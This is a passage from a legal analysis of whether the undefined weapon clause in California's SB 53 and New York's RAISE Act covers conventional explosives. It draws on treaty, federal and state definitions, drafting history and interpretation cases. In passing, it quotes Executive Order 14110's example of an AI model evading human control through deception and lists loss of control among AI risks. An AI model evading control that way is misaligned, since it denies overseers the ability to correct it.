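The UN definition is the oldest of the five. The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments wrote it in 1948 to identify the weapons it would not deal with. The definition lists atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect. It excludes ordinary bombs and shells because the commission itself dealt with those. It uses the word "explosive" only to describe atomic weapons.

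According to Carus, the Department of Defense added high explosives to its definition of weapons of mass destruction in 1998 and went back to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2009. The wider definition was awkward for the military because high explosives fill most of the bombs, shells and missiles that American forces use. Read broadly, it would have classed much of the country's conventional arsenal as weapons of mass destruction.

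Major Alexi Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency’s “WMD” Terminology Problem*, quotes the later military definition. It begins with "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons", the same list in the same order as the weapon clause, and requires that they be capable of "a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". It excludes the means of delivering a weapon, such as an aircraft, if that is a separate part.

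The match in wording weakens the argument that the four adjectives are shorthand for WMD and therefore cover explosives. Under the military definition, WMD means the same four kinds of weapon, and explosives are not among them. The shorthand would include conventional bombs only if WMD were defined by section 2332a or a similar statute, and nothing in the weapon clause points to such a definition.

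### The preparedness law of 1996

The Defense Against Weapons of Mass Destruction Act is the clearest case of Congress leaving explosives out. The Act defines a weapon of mass destruction as one intended or able to kill or seriously injure a significant number of people through toxic or poisonous chemicals, a disease organism, or radiation (50 U.S.C. § 2302).

Congress passed this Act in September 1996, about seventeen months after the Oklahoma City bombing, so it almost certainly knew that a conventional bomb could kill many people. The Act was meant to prepare for attacks that local police and fire departments might not know how to handle. Poison, disease and radiation are a natural group for that purpose because they call for detectors, protective suits and medical treatment that a bombing usually doesn't require.

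Section 2313 of the same chapter does cover explosives. It assigns a Department of Defense official to coordinate the military's help with threats involving "nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical weapons, or high-yield explosives". This list includes the four kinds of weapon in the weapon clause and adds explosives by name. If "chemical weapons" already included large conventional bombs, the addition would be unnecessary. The Department of Energy's part of the section refers only to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

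The chapter's own definition of WMD also omits explosives, so Congress probably added them to the list because they were not already covered. Drafters do sometimes add unnecessary words, however, as section 842(p) shows.

### The definition in surveillance law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs how the US government may spy on foreign powers and their agents. In 2008 Congress extended it to groups that spread weapons of mass destruction internationally, which required defining the term. The government can now treat such a group as a "foreign power" even if it has no connection with a state, unless Americans make up a substantial part of it.

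FISA defines "weapon of mass destruction" in 50 U.S.C. § 1801(p). Its first category is "any explosive, incendiary, or poison gas device" that is designed, intended or able to cause a mass casualty incident. The adjectives are the same as in section 921, but the mass casualty requirement replaces that section's limits on propellant, charge and bore. McVeigh's truck bomb would clearly qualify. A single hand grenade probably would not, although section 1801 sets no minimum number of victims for a "mass casualty incident".

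FISA also has separate categories for toxic chemicals, biological agents, and radiation, and a weapon in any of these categories must threaten a significant number of people. So FISA covers large conventional bombs but does not classify them as chemical weapons.

Of the federal definitions, FISA's comes closest to what a defender of the broad reading would want the AI laws to mean. It excludes small devices and treats a bomb that could kill hundreds like a gas attack that could do the same. The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the RAISE Act has a similar structure, combining a dangerous weapon with a threshold of mass harm. Including explosives in such a scheme would be reasonable policy, but Congress did so in FISA by writing "explosive" and "incendiary" into the text, and neither word appears in the AI laws' weapon clause.

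There is also a weak hint in the word "release", which the weapon clause uses when it covers help with the "creation or release" of a weapon. Congress uses the word for toxic chemicals and radiation in section 2332a, the Act of 1996, FISA and the law on terrorist bombings, but does not use it for explosives in any of those definitions. The clause's phrase therefore sounds more like the provisions on poisons and radiation than the ones on bombs. The hint is weak because the federal definitions refer to releasing a substance or radiation, while the weapon clause refers to releasing the weapon.

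## Definitions in California's and New York's criminal codes

A court in California or New York may find its own state's criminal code a more natural guide to the weapon clause than a treaty or federal statute. California's Penal Code defines "weapon of mass destruction", and New York's Penal Law defines "chemical weapon". Neither definition lists ordinary bombs. But California's covers some vehicles that an attacker uses to cause an explosion, and the loose drafting of New York's definition supports a few literal arguments for the broad reading.

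### California's list of weapons of mass destruction

The wording in California's code closest to the weapon clause is in section 11416, a legislative finding from 1999. As reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, the section declares it necessary to punish the possession, manufacture, use or threatened use of "chemical, biological, nuclear, or radiological weapons". The weapon clause uses the same four adjectives, with the last two in reverse order. The finding also mentions industrial and commercial chemicals used as weapons, but not explosives.

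Section 11417 then defines a weapon of mass destruction. In FindLaw's text, which is current to January 2026, the term includes:

- chemical warfare agents;
- weaponized biological agents, and certain restricted ones;
- nuclear and radiological agents;
- industrial agents that someone intentionally releases as a weapon;
- an aircraft, vessel or vehicle that someone uses "as a destructive weapon".

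The section groups chemical warfare agents mostly by their effects on the body. It lists nerve agents such as sarin, choking agents such as phosgene, blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide, blister agents such as mustard, and incapacitating agents. The list is open-ended and extends to analogs of the named agents, so a court could easily add a new poison, but it would be much harder to add TNT because everything on the list harms by poisoning.

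Section 11417 mentions explosives mainly as a way of spreading something else. A "weaponized" agent is one prepared for dissemination by "explosive, thermal, pneumatic, or mechanical means". An explosive device also counts as a nuclear or radiological agent if it is meant to produce a nuclear yield or is used to spread radioactive material. A conventional explosive that spreads no agent or radioactive material fits neither description.

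The best argument that section 11417 covers plain explosives rests on its rule about industrial materials. Intentionally releasing a "dangerous chemical or hazardous material" that industry generally uses counts as using a weapon of mass destruction if the person intends harm and puts people or animals at risk. Mines and quarries use explosives, and the section exempts the lawful use of chemicals for "mineral extraction". A prosecutor could argue that blasting explosives are hazardous industrial materials and that a bomber releases them by detonating them.

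But "release" is an odd word for detonating an explosive, since the detonation consumes it. The exemption for mining would also make sense if the rule didn't cover explosives, because gold mines use cyanide. And if the rule on industrial materials already covered bombs, the legislature would have had less reason to write a special rule for vehicles that cause explosions.

Under section 11418, according to FindLaw, possessing a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority carries 4, 8 or 12 years' imprisonment. Using one against another person in a form that may cause widespread, disabling illness or injury carries life in prison. The sentence is life without parole if that form could cause widespread death or great bodily injury and someone dies. Other provisions cover attacks on drinking water, the food supply, crops and livestock, which are easier to carry out with a poison or a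 disease than with a bomb.

The exact phrase "chemical weapon" appears in California's offence of threatening to use a weapon of mass destruction. Justia's *The Hertzberg-alarcon California Prevention Of Terrorism Act* (2007) shows that it is no defence that the person who made the threat had no "biological agent, toxin, or chemical weapon". The article, which used the phrase long before SB 53, does not define it, but the obvious equivalent among its defined terms is "chemical warfare agents".

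### Vehicles used to cause fires or explosions

Under section 11417 of California's criminal code, an aircraft, vessel or vehicle is a weapon of mass destruction if someone uses it to cause widespread death or great bodily injury through "a fire or explosion or the release of a chemical, biological, or radioactive agent".

This rule dates from 2002 and was part of the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sangree (2002) reported in *Senate Panel Passes Terror Bill* that the bill, AB 1838, would add airplanes, ships and trucks to the state's list. The American Civil Liberties Union and a group of defence lawyers dropped their opposition after amendments defined biological and chemical agents more specifically. The final votes were 78 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1838* (2002). The governor signed the bill that September.

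A hijacked airliner flown into a tower clearly fits the rule. Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb in Oklahoma City probably would have fitted it, although a defence lawyer could argue that the truck only carried the weapon. If McVeigh had carried the explosives into the building's basement by hand, the rule would not have applied. The section also limits vehicles to those "described in Section 34500 of the Vehicle Code", so a bomb in an ordinary car may fall outside it.

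California already treats some explosive attacks as equivalent to attacks with nerve gas. This is a fair policy argument for the broad reading, but weak evidence that the word "chemical" covers explosives. The legislature listed fire and explosion as alternatives to the release of a chemical agent, which it would not have needed to do if an explosion were simply one kind of chemical release. The weapon in these cases is also the vehicle itself, and expert advice on crashing an airliner is not naturally read as advice on creating or releasing a chemical weapon.

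### The five-pound limit in a version of AB 140

California's law on weapons of mass destruction began as AB 140, a bill by Assembly member Robert Hertzberg. It became chapter 563 of the state's laws for 1999 and took effect on 1 January 2000, according to Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023).

At least one version of AB 140 would have covered ordinary bombs. The University of Vermont's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a collection of legal definitions, quotes a text of the bill that it attributes to a Council of State Governments web page. That text lists chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological and industrial agents, as well as "any destructive device or explosive in excess of five pounds or 2.26 kilograms". If the weight limit applied only to explosives, a hand grenade might have qualified as a destructive device.

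The enacted law left those words out. A November 1999 summary in the Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *Public Safety 1999* (1999) gives the definition with no category for explosives. It lists bomb offences only among the earlier convictions that increased the sentence for possessing a weapon of mass destruction. At the time, a first offender faced 3, 6 or 9 years, and someone with one of those convictions faced 4, 8 or 12. The legislature therefore knew of the bomb laws when it passed AB 140, and it kept them separate.

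Legislators probably considered covering bombs and then decided against it. The enacted definition looks like a more careful redraft, with the word "weaponized" added and a differently worded exemption for researchers. But the quoted version has no date, and the order of the drafts is unconfirmed. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (1999) lists AB 140 among the bills that the chief clerk examined that April, but doesn't give its text. The reason for the difference is also unknown. Legislators may have thought that a bomb was not a weapon of mass destruction, or that existing law punished bombers adequately.

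Even the draft that covered bombs listed them separately from chemical agents, so the order of the drafts does not matter for the meaning of "chemical". An Indiana senate bill quoted in the same collection would also have listed them separately, defining a weapon of mass destruction to include a device containing an explosive, an incendiary, or a toxic or poisonous chemical.

### California's separate law on destructive devices

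California's Penal Code covers ordinary bombs in their own division, which starts at section 18710. Public.Law gives the division's title as *Destructive Devices, Explosives, and Similar Weapons* and lists a separate chapter on hand grenades. Section 18710 makes it a crime to possess a bomb or other destructive device. According to the law firm Shouse Law, a person is guilty only if they knew they had the item and knew it was a destructive device.

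Section 16460 defines "destructive device", and FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* gives the full list. It includes bombs, grenades, explosive missiles, petrol bombs, most guns with a calibre above 0.60 inches (about 15 millimetres), and projectiles with an explosive or incendiary filling. Like the federal definition, California's does not require that the weapon be able to kill many people.

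Section 16460's list of destructive devices includes a sealed device that someone has assembled "for the purpose of causing an explosion by a chemical reaction". This bears directly on the argument that any weapon powered by a chemical reaction is a chemical weapon, because California's legislature described exactly that kind of weapon and classified it as a destructive device.

Another item in section 16460 slightly supports the broad reading. It covers any projectile that contains "any explosive or incendiary material or any other chemical substance", and the word "other" implies that explosives and incendiaries are chemical substances. They are, but a weapon that contains a chemical substance is not necessarily a chemical weapon, and section 16460 does not define it as one. The phrase also means that California's categories can overlap, because a shell filled with nerve agent could be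 both a destructive device and a weapon of mass destruction.

California defines "explosive" separately, in section 16510. In FindLaw's text, the main test is whether a substance's "primary or common purpose" is detonation or rapid combustion, and whether it can give off gas and heat almost instantly. Dynamite meets this test, but chlorine does not. The test depends partly on purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's does, but not on toxicity.

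Section 16510 also slightly weakens one argument for the narrow reading. It refers to a "rapid release of gas and heat", so California's drafters did sometimes use "release" when writing about explosives. But there the word describes what comes out of an explosive, not what a person does with a bomb.

### New York's definition of a chemical weapon

New York's code is more directly useful than California's because it defines the phrase at issue. The definition is in the New York State Senate's *Section 490.05 Definitions*, part of the Penal Law's article on terrorism. It names the Chemical Weapons Convention and closely copies the treaty's tests for toxic chemicals and munitions, but replaces "temporary incapacitation" with "serious physical injury". A high-explosive bomb does not meet the munitions test in either the statute or the treaty.

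New York's definition of "chemical weapon" has a fourth item that is not in the treaty, which covers devices designed to give off life-threatening radiation. Such a device is therefore a chemical weapon in New York even if it contains no poison. The legislature was evidently willing to extend the term well beyond its usual meaning, but it did so for radiation and not for explosives.

The same addition makes the definition fit the RAISE Act poorly. The Act's weapon clause lists radiological and nuclear weapons alongside chemical ones, and "radiological" would add very little if "chemical weapon" already included any device designed to release dangerous radiation. A court that wanted to use section 490.05 would probably have to apply the part about toxic chemicals and ignore the part about radiation.

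The definition in Section 490.05 also lacks the treaty's exception for peaceful and other permitted purposes, and lists simply "a toxic chemical or its precursors". Read alone, it makes TNT a chemical weapon, whether a terrorist or the army owns it, because TNT can kill by poisoning.

This textual argument is stronger than the one available under the treaty, but it makes the definition too broad. By the same reasoning, bleach and petrol are chemical weapons, and a model that explained how to make bleach would be helping to create one. Any protection for legitimate users has to come from outside the definition, such as from the elements of each crime. For example, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law*, section 490.47 punishes a person who "uses, deploys, releases" a select chemical or biological agent with depraved indifference to human life and creates a grave risk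 of death or serious injury. A "select" chemical agent is a chemical weapon that state health regulations have identified.

In its *Legislative Memo*, the New York Civil Liberties Union opposed two state bills on biological and chemical weapons because they would have punished conduct that was "not terroristic in nature". It contrasted them with federal law, which has broad exemptions for peaceful uses.

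The treaty covers equipment designed for direct use with the toxic munitions it has just described. New York's copy also leaves out this link to toxicity, referring only to equipment for use with "munitions or devices". On a very literal reading, a launcher for ordinary grenades would be a chemical weapon even though the grenades themselves would not. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that, so this looks like a copying error.

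The article lists "explosives" in a different definition, that of "material support" for terrorism, alongside items such as "weapons" and "lethal substances". New York's definition of an act of terrorism also covers murder and many other serious felonies when the aim is to intimidate civilians or influence a government, so a prosecutor can treat a deadly bombing as terrorism without calling the bomb a chemical weapon. The definition of those felonies expressly excludes the chemical and biological weapon offences, which the article punishes separately.

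### Laws that put explosives beside chemical threats

Outside the weapons offences, both states have laws that list conventional attacks or explosions separately from chemical ones. One California law requires basic terrorism training for emergency workers to include an overview of "conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats", according to FindLaw. The last four adjectives appear in the same order in SB 53's weapon clause. The legislature added "conventional" to the training law to cover ordinary attacks too, and it could have done the same in SB 53.

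Cal OES, California's emergency agency, makes a similar distinction. The list of abbreviations in its *Hazardous Materials Tool Kit* (2014) expands CBRNE as "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosive". This is weaker evidence than the training law because the legislature did not vote on the list.

New York's emergency law defines a disaster by listing causes. In the New York State Senate's *Section 20 Natural and man-made disasters; policy; definitions* (2021), the list includes "explosion" and, separately, a "nuclear, chemical, biological, or bacteriological release". An older version, in the Town of Stillwater's *Article 2 B 2012* (2017), includes "explosion" but not the words about chemical and biological releases. The legislature added those words later, so it apparently did not think "explosion" already covered a chemical release. But some entries in the list overlap,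 such as "wind" and "storm", or "epidemic" and "disease outbreak", so listing two causes separately does not prove that they are distinct.

New York also omits explosives from one of its counterterrorism office's duties. The office coordinates the equipment that first responders need to detect a "biological, chemical or radiological" attack, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 709-A Office of counterterrorism*. The legislature probably grouped these threats because they call for special detectors, as Congress did in its 1996 preparedness law.

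California's legislature has also borrowed the Penal Code's definitions explicitly, in a pension law for police officers and firefighters. The law presumes that an illness is work-related if it follows exposure to a "biochemical substance". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, the law defines this term by referring to chemical warfare agents and the other agents "as these terms are defined in Section 11417 of the Penal Code". SB 53 has no such reference, so section 11417's list of poisons and its rule on exploding vehicles don't automatically apply to the weapon clause.

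## Where the clause came from and how AI policy uses the phrase

The drafting history of the weapon clause is more direct evidence of its meaning than either state's criminal code, and it mostly supports the narrow reading. Legislative staff summarised the clause as covering "CBRN" weapons and used poison to illustrate the danger of chemical weapons. An earlier California bill had a catch-all wide enough to cover a large conventional bomb, but SB 53 does not.

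### The catch-all in SB 1047

SB 53's predecessor was SB 1047, also by Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four kinds of critical harm that a model might cause or "materially enable":

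- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

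The bill did not define any of the weapons, but the fourth item, a catch-all, made that omission much less important. A truck bomb that kills hundreds of people is about as severe as a gas attack that kills the same number. A developer whose model could give a bomber real help would have had to consider that risk whether or not the bomb was a "chemical" weapon. The catch-all listed no examples, so its limits were open to dispute, but mass murder with explosives is close to the clearest case of what it covered.

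The third item might also have covered help with explosives, because its crimes included "aiding and abetting". If a chatbot explained to a murderer how to build a bomb, and no employee of the developer was watching, someone could have argued that the model was abetting murder with limited oversight. This argument is weak, since the murderer would have been directing the model. SB 53 as enacted does not mention aiding and abetting.

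In SB 1047's findings, the legislature also warned of "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons". This gives some historical support to the argument that the four adjectives are shorthand for WMD. But the examples do not include explosives, and the legislature left the phrase out of SB 53, for which it wrote new findings.

The veto does not explain why SB 53 has no catch-all. In the passages of his message that a later committee analysis quotes, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, ignored whether they were used in risky settings, and lacked an empirical basis. He did not mention the weapons list or the catch-all there.

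### How SB 53 got its present wording

SB 53 began as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April 2025, describes the 27 March version. That version protected employees who reported a "critical risk" of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to occur in one of four ways, which no longer included "other grave harms".

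The committee summarised the first of the four as "the creation and release of a CBRN weapon". This is a paraphrase, so the bill itself may have had "or" where the committee wrote "and". The abbreviation is more informative, since it suggests that the legislature's own staff read the four adjectives as the standard CBRN category, not as CBRNE.

The present wording was in place by 8 July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July. By then the bill required developers to publish safety protocols and separately defined "dangerous capability". The first such capability was providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of one of the four kinds of weapon.

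The threshold was still more than 100 people in July. It was more than 50 in the version of 5 September, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed under the same title on 11 September. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, which tracks the bill, lists amendments on 17 July and more that a committee recommended on 29 August. The change probably came with the later set, because the July analysis summarises the amendments its committee was about to make and none of them lowers the threshold.

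The table compares the main versions in both states.

| Version | Wording on weapons | People killed or seriously injured | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "creation or use" | "mass casualties", with no figure | Yes |
| SB 53, 27 March 2025 | "creation and release", in the committee's paraphrase | More than 100 | No |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | "creation or use" | 100 or more | No |
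| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" | More than 100 | No |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | Same as July | More than 50 | No |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | More than 50 | No |

Some of the changes between July and September particularly affect conventional weapons. Halving the required number of victims means more bombings could meet the threshold. But the July version counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the September version counts only harm from a single incident. Ten bombings that each killed ten people could meet the September threshold if their deaths were added together as part of one campaign, as the July wording allowed, but they might not qualify under the September wording.

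The September version also dropped assistance with cyberattacks. In the July version, a model had a dangerous capability if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law covers a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. As a result, the weapon clause is the only branch of the definition written for a model that helps a person do harm.

Another difference from SB 1047 slightly favours the broad reading. SB 1047's weapons branch required mass casualties, but under SB 53 more than $1 billion in property damage is enough. That change fits explosives and incendiaries, which destroy buildings, better than it fits nerve gas. However, the same threshold applies to all three branches of SB 53's definition, so the drafters may not have had bombs in mind. Nuclear weapons also destroy property, and decontaminating a city after a radiological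 attack could easily cost more than $1 billion.

The committee analyses do not explain why "use" became "release", a verb that suits explosives less well. The rules for interpreting statutes determine what a court might infer from the new verb or from the missing catch-all.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed its own wording in 2025 and then replaced it with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used SB 1047's term "critical harm" and its phrase "creation or use", but not its catch-all. It limited the sources of critical harm to the four kinds of weapon and a model that commits or abets a crime without meaningful human intervention.

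Under that text, a model had only to cause or "materially enable" the harm. Its help did not have to be "expert-level", so fairly basic advice could have counted if it made the difference. If an "intervening human actor" did the harm, such as a terrorist following a model's advice, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

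Governor Hochul signed this version in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm says the amendments address her concerns by aligning the Act with California's law. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), dates from 8 January 2026.

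The amendment was more specific about the quality of help required, but it still did not define the weapons. New York also changed "use" to "release" when it adopted California's whole definition, so the change is weak evidence of what New York's legislators thought about bombs. If the word was chosen deliberately, California's legislators probably made that choice.

From 2028, the office that administers New York's RAISE Act must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends to the Act. The office could use the report to propose a definition of "chemical weapon", a term that California's annual review of definitions does not cover.

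### The stated purpose of the clause

California's finding (j), which gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk, appears to take its list from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. A working group wrote that report at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, and Senator Wiener quotes nearly the same words from it in the July analysis. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the clause covers, so the absence of explosives from the finding is only weak evidence that the clause excludes them.

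Another passage from the same report, quoted in a California State Senate press release, is closer to the clause. In it, the working group says it found more evidence that AI models contribute to "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) weapons risks for novices". Like the Senate committee, the working group used the abbreviation without an "E". The reference to novices also suggests that "expert-level assistance" may mean help that lets an amateur do what normally takes a specialist.

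The Assembly committee's September analysis is the best evidence of what "chemical" was supposed to mean. Its passage headed "Chemical weapons" describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In six hours the system produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules that might be deadlier than any known agent.

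Such agents are chemical weapons as the Chemical Weapons Convention defines them. The committee gave no other example and did not mention explosives or incendiaries in its analysis. It also discussed biological weapons in the usual sense, describing a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour.

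However, the analysis only gives an example, not a definition. Staff wrote it to explain the bill to legislators, and they would naturally choose a striking experiment over a discussion of borderline cases. At most, it shows that legislators who read it days before the final votes would have associated "chemical weapon" with poison, and that nothing in it would have made them think of bombs.

The committee also explained why the bill singles out these dangers. It adopted the working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee wrote that each danger in the definition involves a capability that used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person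 through making a new pathogen.

This reasoning gives the legislature a plausible motive for leaving explosives out. Bomb-making instructions have circulated for decades, so a model that provides them probably adds less risk than one that helps people make a new pathogen.

But the marginal-risk argument doesn't fit every case. Building a very large, reliable bomb also takes expertise, and a model could supply it by correcting a user's mistakes one at a time, which a recipe cannot do. Even under the broad reading, the definition's exclusion for public information would rule out ordinary bomb recipes, so the definition would cover only advice that a bomber could not easily get elsewhere. The argument therefore better explains why nobody thought to mention explosives than why they should be excluded.

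Industry groups do not seem to have found the list of weapons unclear. The September analysis quotes at length from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, which wanted further changes to the bill. They objected to the focus on large developers, the penalties and the reporting deadlines, and called the whistleblower provision's standard of "specific and substantial danger" subjective. In the parts of the letter the committee printed, they did not ask what counted as a chemical weapon. Companies that expected to assess their models for help with ordinary bombs would have had good reason to ask.

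Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, summarised the bill's scope more loosely in a letter of support. It described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to a "mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", without listing any weapons. That description is broad enough to include a plane crash as well as a large bombing.

New York's sponsors talked mainly about bioweapons. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, published after the June 2025 vote, describes the bill's aim as protecting against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm and destruction". The last part of that phrase is broad enough to include bombs. But the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, from December 2025, lists only help with creating bioweapons and automated criminal activity as examples of severe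 risks. Both announcements concern the 2025 text, which the legislature later replaced.

### The phrase in other AI policies

The four adjectives were already familiar in AI policy when the two legislatures adopted them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used them to define a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The order gave three examples of such a threat:

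- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

These correspond closely to the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in SB 53's definition. The order also used 10^26 computing operations as a reporting threshold, the same figure both states use to define a frontier model. California's drafters may have had the order in mind, although the Assembly committee credits SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report with inspiring the bill's scope.

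Like the state laws, the order did not define any of the weapons, though it defined terms such as "synthetic biology" and "watermarking". But it introduced its three examples with "such as", so officials could have treated help with large conventional bombs as a serious risk to public safety without calling the bombs chemical weapons. SB 53 and the RAISE Act made a similar set of examples a closed list.

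This shared vocabulary is evidence of how an informed reader would have understood the clause in 2025, because people who worked on AI safety used "CBRN" as a fixed term and the legislatures wrote for developers who knew it well. It is weaker evidence of what legislators decided, because drafters who copy a standard phrase may never consider borderline cases. The history therefore does not prove that either legislature considered explosives and chose to exclude them.

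The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the AI Act, lists CBRN risks among four "systemic risks" that every company signing its safety chapter must assess. The other three are loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety. A company could therefore have to assess the danger from a model that gave unusually good help with large bombs, even if explosives are not part of CBRN.

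## How a court or agency would read the undefined words

A judge interpreting the weapon clause would start with its words and turn to the drafting history later, if at all. Most rules for interpreting statutes favour the narrow reading, though some support it less than its defenders might expect. The best support for the broad reading is a provision of SB 53 that requires courts to construe the Act liberally.

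The question could reach a court after a bombing. Frontier developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A large developer might learn that its model gave the bomber expert help, but not report it because it thinks the bomb was not a chemical weapon. Under the text the California Legislature passed, the state's Attorney General could then sue for up to $1 million per violation. The New York Legislature set the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private parties cannot sue for these penalties in either state, but a California employee could raise the same question in a retaliation lawsuit.

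In *Dyna-Med, Inc. v. Fair Employment & Housing Com* (Panelli, 1987), the California Supreme Court set out the usual order of steps for reading a statute. Judges give words their ordinary meaning, try to give every word some effect, and read them in context and alongside other laws on the same subject. If doubt remains, they consider the consequences of each reading. They may also look at the law's history. New York's highest court likewise starts with the plain meaning and reads a statute as a whole, as it explained in *Town of Aurora v Village of E. Aurora*.

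### Ordinary meaning and the *Bond* case

The US Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered another toxic chemical online. Over about seven months, she went to the woman's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend noticed the chemicals every time but one, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

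Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon under section 229, the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. They argued that the statute's definition applied because the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment against her. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court held that Congress had not intended the statute to cover a "run of the mill" assault.

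Roberts relied partly on how people use English. He wrote that using a chemical weapon is very different from using a chemical in a way that causes some harm. He reasoned that an ordinary person would not associate Bond's chemicals with "instruments of chemical warfare", and that an educated speaker would not call what she did an attack with a chemical weapon.

The same speaker would not call a truck bomb a chemical weapon either. It is certainly a weapon, since one dictionary definition in the opinion gives a missile as an example of a weapon, but nobody describes an air raid with ordinary bombs as chemical warfare. A court considers ordinary meaning first, and that meaning strongly favours the narrow reading.

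Nobody in *Bond* had used explosives, so the case is not a ruling on them. Roberts also thought that the natural meaning of "chemical weapon" depends partly on the circumstances, and suggested that Bond's chemicals might have been chemical weapons if she had poisoned a city's water supply with them. A defender of the broad reading could rightly reply that a truck bomb is just as grave, but Roberts's example is about when a poison counts as a chemical weapon, and a blast isn't a poison however grave the attack.

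The Court also relied on federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states. The national government has limited powers and leaves most ordinary crime to the states, so the Court presumes that Congress has not intruded on local criminal law unless a statute clearly shows that it meant to. Pennsylvania's assault and harassment laws already covered what Bond did.

That presumption does not help interpret SB 53 or the RAISE Act. State legislatures have general authority to make laws for the public good, so a California judge who read a California statute broadly would not shift power from the states to the federal government. The penalties are also milder, since the AI laws impose civil penalties on companies, while a person who violates section 229 can be imprisoned for life. Someone arguing for the narrow reading can cite *Bond* for the ordinary meaning of "chemical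 weapon", but not for a rule against reading statutes broadly.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought the majority had misread section 229. He argued that the section's definition plainly covered her, but that Congress had no constitutional power to punish her under it. In his view, the ordinary meaning of a term is irrelevant once a legislature has clearly defined it. Neither California nor New York defined "chemical weapon" in its AI law, so Scalia's approach also leads to the ordinary meaning.

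He also complained that the majority had left a vague test that would make people weigh all the circumstances to know whether they were committing a felony. AI developers have a milder version of this problem. Both states forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A developer that openly adopted the narrow reading would have a good defence under that exemption, but it would not have the same defence for failing to report an incident.

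### Technical meaning

Some words have a special legal meaning, and courts may assume that a legislature used them in that sense. Notes published with the New York Supreme Court's *Hellwig v. Blumenberg* give New York's old rule that words with a "precise and well settled meaning" in law keep that meaning in a statute unless the legislature unmistakably intended something else.

"Chemical weapon" has a nearly settled meaning, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, the federal criminal code and New York's Penal Law all define it mainly by toxicity. "Weapon of mass destruction" has no settled meaning.

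A California court might be less willing to look for a technical meaning. Vogel (2002), in *Consumer Advocacy Group, Inc. v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, a California appeals court decision, assumed that an undefined phrase had its common meaning rather than a technical one. But voters had passed the law in that case by ballot initiative, and few voters are specialists. The readers of SB 53 are mostly AI developers and regulators, who know "CBRN" as a fixed expression. The court's choice of approach hardly matters, since specialists and ordinary speakers both use "chemical weapon" for a weapon that poisons.

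### Neighbouring words

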